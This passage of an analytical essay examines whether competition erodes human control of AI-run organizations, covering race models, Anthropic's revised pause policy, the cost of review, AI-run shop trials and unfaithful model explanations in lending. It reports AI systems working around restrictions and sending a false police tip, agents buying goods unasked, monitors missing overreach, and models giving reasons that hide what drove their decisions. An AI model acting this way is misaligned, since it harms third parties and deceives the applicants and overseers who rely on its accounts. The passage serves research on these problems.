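One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms and AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, so *s* is 0.70 of a wage. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income and would have spent half of the income they lose in the sector, so *d* is 0.35. With *m* at 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks and raises its profit by 1.6 percent of its original wage bill. If all seven stopped at 35 percent, each would gain 6.1 percent. A firm that stopped at 35 percent while the other six automated 65 percent would lose 2.9 percent. Firms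 that know these figures still automate 65 percent of their tasks, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would hold and that only a tax on automation would fully remove the excess automation. In the example, the tax would be 0.30 of a wage per task, which equals the part of the lost demand that falls on other firms. A universal basic income would raise incomes but would not change the incentive to automate. The conclusion depends on displaced workers earning less afterwards. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

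The firms in this model all decide once, at the same time, so there is no threat of retaliation to sustain restraint as there is in Fudenberg and Koh's race. Three or four firms that compete in the same market every year might manage to keep their safeguards, but a few hundred probably could not, because nobody would notice one more firm dropping them.

Replacing workers is also different from dropping oversight, since an organization can automate much of its work and still be directed by humans. But the incentive is similar wherever a firm pays the full cost of a safeguard and shares the benefit with its competitors. If one lender's careful review makes people trust lenders in general, its rivals gain some of that trust without paying for the review.

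### Experiments with people and language models

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, they split the prize.

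Unsafe choices carried a private risk, but only for participants who won the race. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

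The payoffs suggest one reason why the maximum made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, two participants who always choose Safe each expect 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that participant wins the whole prize and expects about 103 points with the 60 percent maximum, or 99 with the 90 percent maximum. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore very tempting in both groups, and the difference in risk hardly affected its value.

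The paper's title refers to findings from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their main hypotheses had failed. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is imitation, with participants more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the two players were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9.

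The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). It did not hold for participants who had just played Unsafe. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so these patterns do not establish cause and effect. The experiment did not vary the strength of the competition, and its setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

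For AI-run organizations, how AI systems behave in the same position matters at least as much. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models and compared their first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with two Claude models at 22 and 33 percent.

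The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but the gap in progress mattered most for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took risks 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the researchers told it that it was playing an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the order reversed, to 50 percent when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading.

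It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The results therefore can't show that any model has a stable attitude to safety, but they do show that when a company leaves competitive decisions to an AI system, its choice of model and instructions may determine how it responds to a rival's shortcut, perhaps without the company knowing it.

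### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented case of a company loosening its own safety rule with competitors in mind. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

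On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. In place of the general duty to pause came three new requirements:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals for safety work. The company grades its own progress toward them, but they are not binding.
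- **Risk Reports**, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the models are, which safeguards protect against the danger, and why the benefits justify what remains.
- **External review** is mandatory when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish their findings.

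The policy defined a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems create the same risks. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

An appendix on competitors keeps a duty to delay, but only under certain conditions. The last row of the table describes a case the appendix does not cover.

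| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
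| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No duty to delay |

Race models describe the case without a duty. The other conditions resemble Fudenberg and Koh's strategy for joint restraint, in which a leader waits for its rival and firms that are level hold back together. But if every developer adopted the same appendix, each would have to match the others' safeguards only after seeing strong evidence of them, so it would be stable for all of them to be careful or for none to be. Applying the appendix also requires knowing about competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

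Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described it as mostly a clarification. Another April revision gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. In July the company narrowed internal access to the complete Risk Reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

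The new requirements have produced some results. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of having an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

### Whether competition was the cause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth and away from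 safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. As an example, it cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and the earlier wording supports them. A commitment to stop is valuable mainly because it binds a company when stopping would hurt it, and Anthropic rewrote this one before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard. In its defense, the company had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly and gave its reasons. It also explicitly rejected the option of keeping the old wording and defining future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. This openness lets outsiders see what they lost, but it does not help anyone who had relied on the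 promise to pause.

The evidence that competition caused the change is mixed. Anthropic points to competitors, but a company has an obvious interest in blaming them rather than its own wish to grow. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen." It names no competitor that took its customers by having weaker safeguards. It reports that its existing safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Up to that point, its example seems to have made other developers more cautious.

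Anthropic most plausibly acted on what it expected competitors to do. That fits the middle range of the race models, where whether a firm holds back depends on what it believes about its rival. The case doesn't show that a developer that kept its promise would have fallen behind, because Anthropic changed the rule before anyone could find out. It also doesn't separate the effect of competition from the other reasons for the change. If one company cannot build the required protection, the old rule would have stopped its development even with no rivals.

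*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. A document from the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

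So a developer that had given up its general duty to pause still paused in an intensely competitive market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that accompanied the announcement, says the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing in November, but it could reverse that choice. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

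A pause in general release also falls short of the old commitment, which covered development. A pause alone does not stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally. It can also lengthen the delay before rivals can see what a developer has built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay makes joint restraint harder to sustain unless the developer discloses its internal progress.

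### A pause rule compared with human direction

Like a standard for human direction, a developer's pause rule requires a firm to give up speed for a benefit that goes largely to other people, and it depends on the firm's word unless an outsider enforces it. A pause rule can also reserve for people the large decision of whether to continue at all.

A commitment to pause limits what a company builds, while human direction is about who decides. A developer whose managers approve every step can still race its rivals, and an AI-run company could follow a rule to stop at a certain level of risk. The costs also differ, because a pause can hold back a whole generation of products, whereas a lender that has a person review its loan refusals pays for each review. Anthropic's case is therefore better evidence of how long voluntary promises last than of whether firms can afford human control.

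Anthropic dropped a general duty to stop, but committed to publishing its reasons for risky decisions and, in some cases, letting outsiders examine them. The commitments it kept and added are closer to answerability. At least for this company, it was easier to promise to explain a risky decision than to promise not to make it.

The greatest difference between AI developers and lenders is who suffers when a safeguard fails. An AI catastrophe would ruin the careful developer along with the careless one, so each has a selfish reason to want the other to slow down, and sometimes to slow down first itself. A lender that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants does its competitor no harm and may send it customers. Two lenders therefore have no shared disaster to avoid by keeping an agreement. If review costs more than it brings in, each gains by dropping it whatever the other does, unless a regulator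 or a court makes dropping it expensive.

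## Human control and its cost per decision

Whether a lender gains by dropping human review depends on how much the review costs and how much it brings in. Of the four standards, cost makes human control the most vulnerable to competition, at least in its usual form, where a person approves each decision. That person must spend time on every application, including the great majority that nobody would have questioned, and every applicant has to wait. By contrast, a lender hears an appeal only when an applicant lodges one, and it pays compensation only after it has done harm.

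### What a review costs

Suppose officers at the human-directed lender spend six minutes on each application. A million applications a year then take 100,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 60 people. At $60 an hour, that costs $6 million a year, or $6 per application. If the officers read only the 300,000 refusals, the cost falls to $1.8 million. If they read a random 1 percent of all applications, it falls to $60,000.

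Delay costs money too. An AI system can decide on a loan application at eleven at night, but the officer doesn't approve it until the next morning. If 2 percent of the 700,000 successful applicants have accepted another offer by then, and each loan would have earned $200, the lender loses a further $2.8 million. It could avoid this loss by paying for a night shift, but that would add to its wage bill.

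Both lenders also pay for the AI system's work. As that work gets cheaper, the comparison gets worse for the lender that keeps its officers. The table shows the cost of deciding one application, using invented prices for the AI work.

| AI work per application | AI-run lender | Officers review every application | Officers review 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 (2 times the rival's cost) | $6.06 (1.01 times) |
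| $0.60 | $0.60 | $6.60 (11 times) | $0.66 (1.1 times) |
| $0.06 | $0.06 | $6.06 (101 times) | $0.12 (2 times) |

In every row, reviewing everything costs $6 more per decision than reviewing nothing. That is 0.03 percent of a $20,000 loan, which few borrowers would notice, but 6 percent of a $100 payday loan. Competition therefore threatens review of small decisions long before review of large ones.

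The gap in dollars also widens because organizations make more decisions when each one costs less. At 6 cents per decision, a lender could reset the credit limits of 700,000 borrowers every week. The AI work for those 36.4 million decisions a year would cost about $2.2 million, while six-minute human reviews would cost $218 million. No lender would pay that, so one that insisted on human approval of each change would keep setting limits once a year and lose whatever its rival earned from weekly adjustments.

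### From approval to sampling

Organizations usually give up human approval of every decision in stages. First they let decisions take effect at once and have people review them afterwards, which removes the delay but takes as many hours. Later they review only a sample, which removes most of the hours. Reviewers who could have stopped a mistake before it hurt anyone can then only try to undo it, and sampling leaves most mistakes uncorrected.

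A medical pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October 2026 without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If 10,000 patients use the service, a physician will have approved prescriptions in advance for 1 percent of them.

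The pilot limits the system to a short list of topical treatments, and a doctor who finds a poor choice a week later can usually still change the treatment. The same review schedule would be much harder to defend for surgery. Even for acne, if physicians found no serious errors among the 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), or 60 patients in 10,000. Physicians would have to rely on the weekly sample to find errors too rare to show up in the early reviews.

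A sample is more likely to reveal a fault that affects many applicants. Suppose officers at the human-directed lender read 10,000 of its million files, chosen at random. A fault that affects 1,000 applicants will turn up about ten times, and a competent officer will probably see the pattern. A fault that affects 50 applicants has a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once. In either case, an applicant with a wrong decision has a 1 in 100 chance that an officer will read her file, so she benefits mainly if the lender also corrects the files its officers did not read.

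Sampling can still be enough for human control, since neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each decision. Control depends on somebody understanding the findings and being able to change the system in response. A lender that samples diligently and corrects its model may have more control than one whose officers approve a thousand files a week and never compare them.

Software developers have gone through a similar change without a regulator setting the schedule. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, normally needs its user's permission to edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent approved 93 percent of these permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with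 about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

The 93 percent approval rate is weak evidence that users weren't reading the requests, because someone who carefully read every request from a reliable agent might approve just as many. The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners, which suggests that many experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be better supervision, but it works because a developer is at the screen and wants the program to run, while a loan officer has no such stake in a stranger's application.

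### Signing without reading

An organization legally required to keep a person involved can comply in name only, which is cheaper than any of these options. If the lender's officers spend 20 seconds on each application instead of six minutes, the annual bill falls from $6 million to about $333,000, and the lender can still report that a person approved every decision. This saves almost as much as repealing the requirement would, and it attracts far less attention.

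Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms without fixing them. The official who signs may then take the blame for a system that somebody else chose. Green proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. He surveyed the policies himself but relies on other researchers' experiments for his claim about human ability.

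Green's proposal would also change how the cost depends on the number of applications. A trial of whether officers actually catch the model's mistakes costs the same whether the lender goes on to decide a thousand applications or a million. If the lender decided a million in the first year, a $600,000 trial would cost 60 cents per application, a tenth of the cost of reviewing them all. But the lender would have to repeat the trial whenever the model changed substantially, and a failed trial would leave it with no approved way to use the system.

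Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI wears down people's ability to oversee it. A reviewer who only approves gets little practice in the underlying work, loses track of what the system is doing, and is least prepared when something unusual happens. They trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. AI agents make the problem worse because they produce long records of plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

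Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, has solid experimental support. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55 percent when the automation failed, although they had the information to catch the fault. At least one study has also measured lost skill directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes may explain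 part of the drop.

Other parts are closer to conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's work. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train the next model on those approvals, and the model learns to produce plans that are easy to approve. They report no case of this. Nobody seems to have run the most important experiment for testing the thesis, which would be to track the same reviewers of AI agents for a year or two and compare how many errors they caught at the beginning and the end.

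Critics may reply that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle how quickly people learn, and the developers who stopped approving every step and interrupted more often seem to have been adapting.

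Fatigue is not the only reason reviewers sign off on decisions without properly checking them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point to reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority, all of which the employer controls. A lender that sets its officers a target of 180 files an hour has decided that they will not read the files, even if its policy calls for human judgment.

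According to the World Economic Forum's article, European regulators do not accept a token review as a way around the General Data Protection Regulation's limits on fully automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the data. But a careless approval carries the same signature as a careful one, so a regulator who checks only for signatures has almost no chance of detecting a token review.

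Planted errors would raise that chance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding known mistakes to the material and counting how many the reviewer misses. If one file in a hundred were planted, the lender would pay for 10,000 extra reviews a year, or $60,000. They also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. If officers spent a tenth of their paid hours on this practice, the $6 million bill would rise to about $6.7 million. These measures make human control more effective but also more expensive compared with a rival that has none.

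### Where people still earn their keep

Even without a legal duty, a firm would pay for human control if AI systems did worse work without it, as they still do on open-ended tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

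These tasks are hard and have few checkable answers, and the results are little evidence about whether a $300 loan needs a person's approval. They are more relevant to board decisions, such as which market to enter. A company that left those decisions to today's models would save a few salaries, but the work would fall below the standard Epoch AI accepts from its own staff.

A second AI system could do the review and remove most of its cost, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious defect in a reviewer. Anthropic's automatic mode for its coding agent uses a model to block dangerous actions. In the company's tests, that model missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. This is worse than an attentive person would do, but much better than someone who clicks "approve" without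 looking.

Most trials in which AI ran a whole business have lost money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Lichtenberg describes the premise as a business with no human input. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A later version added an AI "chief executive" to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. The agents managed small tasks well but planned badly and tended to put pleasing customers ahead of earning money.

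A year later the models were better and the shops bigger, but their finances had not improved much. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found Andon Market down from $100,000 to $60,000 in September, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignored the agent's instructions because following them would have left the sales floor unattended. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded the takings.

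The café's staff had to exercise a good deal of judgment that nobody had planned for. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. No rule required a person to approve these orders, and the baristas found out when the goods arrived.

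Listen Labs, which sells AI-run customer interviews, tried a purely digital business. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes an agent that ran 2,000 interviews in two weeks, tested 100 product ideas and launched an app giving advice on clothes and hair. More than 400 people paid for the app, which took in $1,293. The company spent $2,000 on advertising, not counting the 163 million tokens (the units of text for which AI providers charge) that the agent used. There were hints in an early study that customers needed to trust the product before they would pay, but the agent ignored them until it found the same thing several studies later.

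"Zero-person" also slightly overstated the agent's independence. The agent could not show a face and an identity card to open an advertising account, or enter the live payment keys. When it needed a person, it wrote a task and a member of staff carried it out. Other companies' identity rules kept people involved but hardly in control, since the staff were taking instructions from the software.

The best results come from Skyfall AI, a startup that set out to buy a small company and let AI run it. In July 2026, it planned to spend up to $1 million and double the company's revenue in six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). By November it had bought three companies. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, another's was 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the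 third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI says revenue at the weaker business had been falling for five years and has now stabilized.

A business that kept growing at the first figure's rate could quickly displace human-directed competitors. But the numbers come from Skyfall, which has not named the businesses. Revenue isn't profit, and doubling revenue is easier for a very small firm. The growth covers a quarter, while the AI had been in charge for "over two months," so some of the growth may have come before it took over. Skyfall also had 25 researchers when it announced its plan, which is a lot of human attention for three small businesses.

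Skyfall, the business most eager to advertise an AI chief executive, also keeps some human control. The owner sets the goals and writes rules that sort actions into four classes: those the system may take on its own, those it may take but must report to the owner, those that need approval, and those it may not take. An owner might let it issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. A threshold like this reserves human review for decisions where it is worth the cost. If a review costs $6 and the AI wrongly grants one $30 refund in ten, reviewing every such refund saves at most $3 per refund on average, which is half the cost of the review.

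None of these trials included a comparable business run by people, so they cannot show how much the AI was to blame. A shop with odd stock and high rent might have failed under a human manager too. The trials do show that AI-run firms had no general cost advantage in 2026, even with free help from staff who fixed their mistakes. Established companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, close to 7 percent of finance chiefs at large American companies use AI agents in live work, and they use them for structured, repeatable tasks.

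AI developers have their own reasons to keep control. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

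Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though its rivals were under no obligation to follow. The suspension made its tests less realistic. The sacrifice was modest, since customers do not pay for internal evaluations, and another embarrassment with the police could have done more harm. The control also took little human effort, because people made one decision and software could then enforce it on every later action without anyone approving each one.

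### When control turns into a cost

Review pays for itself as long as it saves the firm more than it costs. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *u* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *L* what an uncaught error costs the firm. With a review at $6, control is an advantage when

*e* × *u* × *L* ≥ $6

The left side is the survival condition's benefit *b* for a single decision. For a lender, *L* differs greatly between the two kinds of mistake. In this example, a wrongly approved loan loses $5,000 on average, while a wrong refusal loses only the $200 the loan would have earned. The table compares two models. The first errs in 2 percent of cases, and officers catch half of its errors. The later model errs in 0.2 percent of cases, and officers, who have grown used to its being right, catch a fifth of its errors.

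| | Saved per review of an approval | Saved per review of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | $50 | $2 |
| Later model | $2 | $0.08 |

With the earlier model, the lender has a financial reason to check approvals but not refusals. Competition would therefore remove the officers who protect applicants long before those who protect the lender's money. With the later model, neither check is worth its cost to the lender. The later model makes a tenth as many errors, but reviewing its decisions is worth only 1/25 as much, because reviewers also become less watchful when errors are rarer.

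Officers also make mistakes. If an officer overturns one correct refusal in 200, the lender loses about $25 per review, much more than the $2 that the review saves. The most profitable reviewer is then one who never overturns a refusal. A lender can end up with such reviewers without intending to, if it tracks losses on the loans that officers approved on review but not the good customers they wrongly turned away.

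A penalty can persuade the lender to keep officers reviewing refusals. Ignoring the officers' own mistakes, reviewing 300,000 refusals costs the lender $1.8 million a year and saves it $600,000 with the earlier model, so the expected penalty for dropping the review must be at least $1.2 million a year. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must be at least $12 million. With the later model, the review saves almost nothing, so the fine must be almost $18 million.

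Approval of each decision also becomes harder to justify. Under the earlier model, the officers correct 3,000 wrong refusals a year at a cost of $600 each. Under the later one, they correct 120 of only 600, at $15,000 each. A legislature that cared a great deal about refused applicants could reasonably spend the money on them in another way. So approval of each decision can lose political support because the AI has improved, as easily as through lobbying.

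Human direction of the whole system is much less exposed to competition, because its cost hardly depends on the number of decisions. Five full-time people who set the lending policy, study samples, investigate odd results and can switch the model off would cost about $480,000 a year. For a lender with a million applications a year, that is 48 cents per application, or little more than a cent per decision if the lender also resets every credit limit weekly. The five would need to understand lending well enough to recognize a bad pattern, but they would not need to catch every error. Loan officers used to learn to recognize such patterns by deciding applications themselves, so a lender that stops employing officers will have to train these five people another way.

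## Answerability and the price of giving reasons

A lender that no longer has people approve each application can still answer for its refusals, at a small fraction of what those approvals cost. It owes its reasons after the decision, so writing them doesn't keep applicants waiting. An AI system can write the reasons, while people take questions and check that the reasons are true.

### What an answer costs

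Suppose a lender's AI system saves a record of every application and drafts a letter of reasons for every refusal, at 1 cent each. One full-time officer, whose name is on the letters, answers questions from applicants and regulators. Auditors spend half an hour on each of 10,000 files, 1 percent of the total, comparing the decision with the record and, for refusals, with the letter.

| Item | Cost per year |
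|---|---|
| Letters for 300,000 refusals | $3,000 |
| Records of 1,000,000 applications | $10,000 |
| Named officer | $96,000 |
| Audit of 1 percent of files | $300,000 |
| Total | $409,000 |

This comes to 41 cents per application, compared with $6 for an officer to review each one. The cost also hardly rises with volume, because a random sample of 10,000 files shows the share of bad letters about as precisely for 36 million decisions as for one million.

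The audit accounts for almost three quarters of the cost, and its absence is the one outsiders would be least likely to notice. If the lender cancels it, the letters still go out, the officer still answers the phone, and applicants can't tell whether their letters have been checked. This nominal compliance costs $109,000 a year.

Public descriptions of AI agents show a similar imbalance. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals and policy documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, 4 showed an independent check on its work, and 1 showed a way to challenge it. The sample was chosen for rich detail and included only public documents, so companies may have controls that they do not describe. Even a complete record may be unavailable to the officer. Reporting on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues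 (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs.

### Reasons that do not match the decision

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. American law already requires this of lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that when a lender uses a credit scoring system, those reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. A clerk with a traditional scorecard can look up on which items the applicant lost the most points.

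A language model has no such list. It can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that text is also output and may not describe how it reached the answer. Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into a question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. When reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time, according to a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

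Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a lender's work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They made paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then looked for attributes that changed decisions but that the model cited in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

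One sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, in favor of minority religions. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the applicant, but decided that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other version. Five of the seven models favored women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, mostly without citing gender. An AI system wrote the paired versions, and some may have differed in more than the intended attribute.

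Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four models each of 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, changing only the neighborhood data so that the same borrower appeared to live either in an area with a large minority population or in a mostly White one. The largest gap in refusal rates was for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model refused 54.7 percent of applications, compared with 34.0 percent when the same borrowers appeared to live in White areas.

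The stated reasons were often plainly wrong. The files contained no credit history, but a model adapted for finance cited credit history in about half of its refusals for Black areas in Georgia. Another model refused both versions at nearly the same rate, but in New York it gave "Other" as the reason in 51.3 percent of refusals for Hispanic areas and 7.7 percent for White ones. Instructions to be fair made the reasons vaguer, and the number of comparisons in which "Other" was given significantly more often for minority areas rose from 20 to 35 out of 60. However, the models were small, and the sparse files may have led them to rely more on the neighborhood than a real lender's system would.

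Other research is more favorable to stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* mentions a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. Those findings are less reassuring for lending, since a model probably needs few written steps to refuse a small loan. Neither lending experiment covered the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but a lender can't assume this without testing them.

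### What the officer can honestly say

When an applicant asks why she was refused, the officer can truthfully tell her what information the system had, which version of the model made the decision, and what it wrote. But if he says the model's written reasoning caused the refusal, he may be telling her something false without knowing it.

He can learn more by running her application again with one fact changed. If the refusal becomes an approval when he removes her postcode, the postcode mattered, whatever reason the letter gives. At 60 cents per run, twenty such tests cost $12. They work only if the lender has kept her exact file and the version of the model that assessed it, so the record has to include both.

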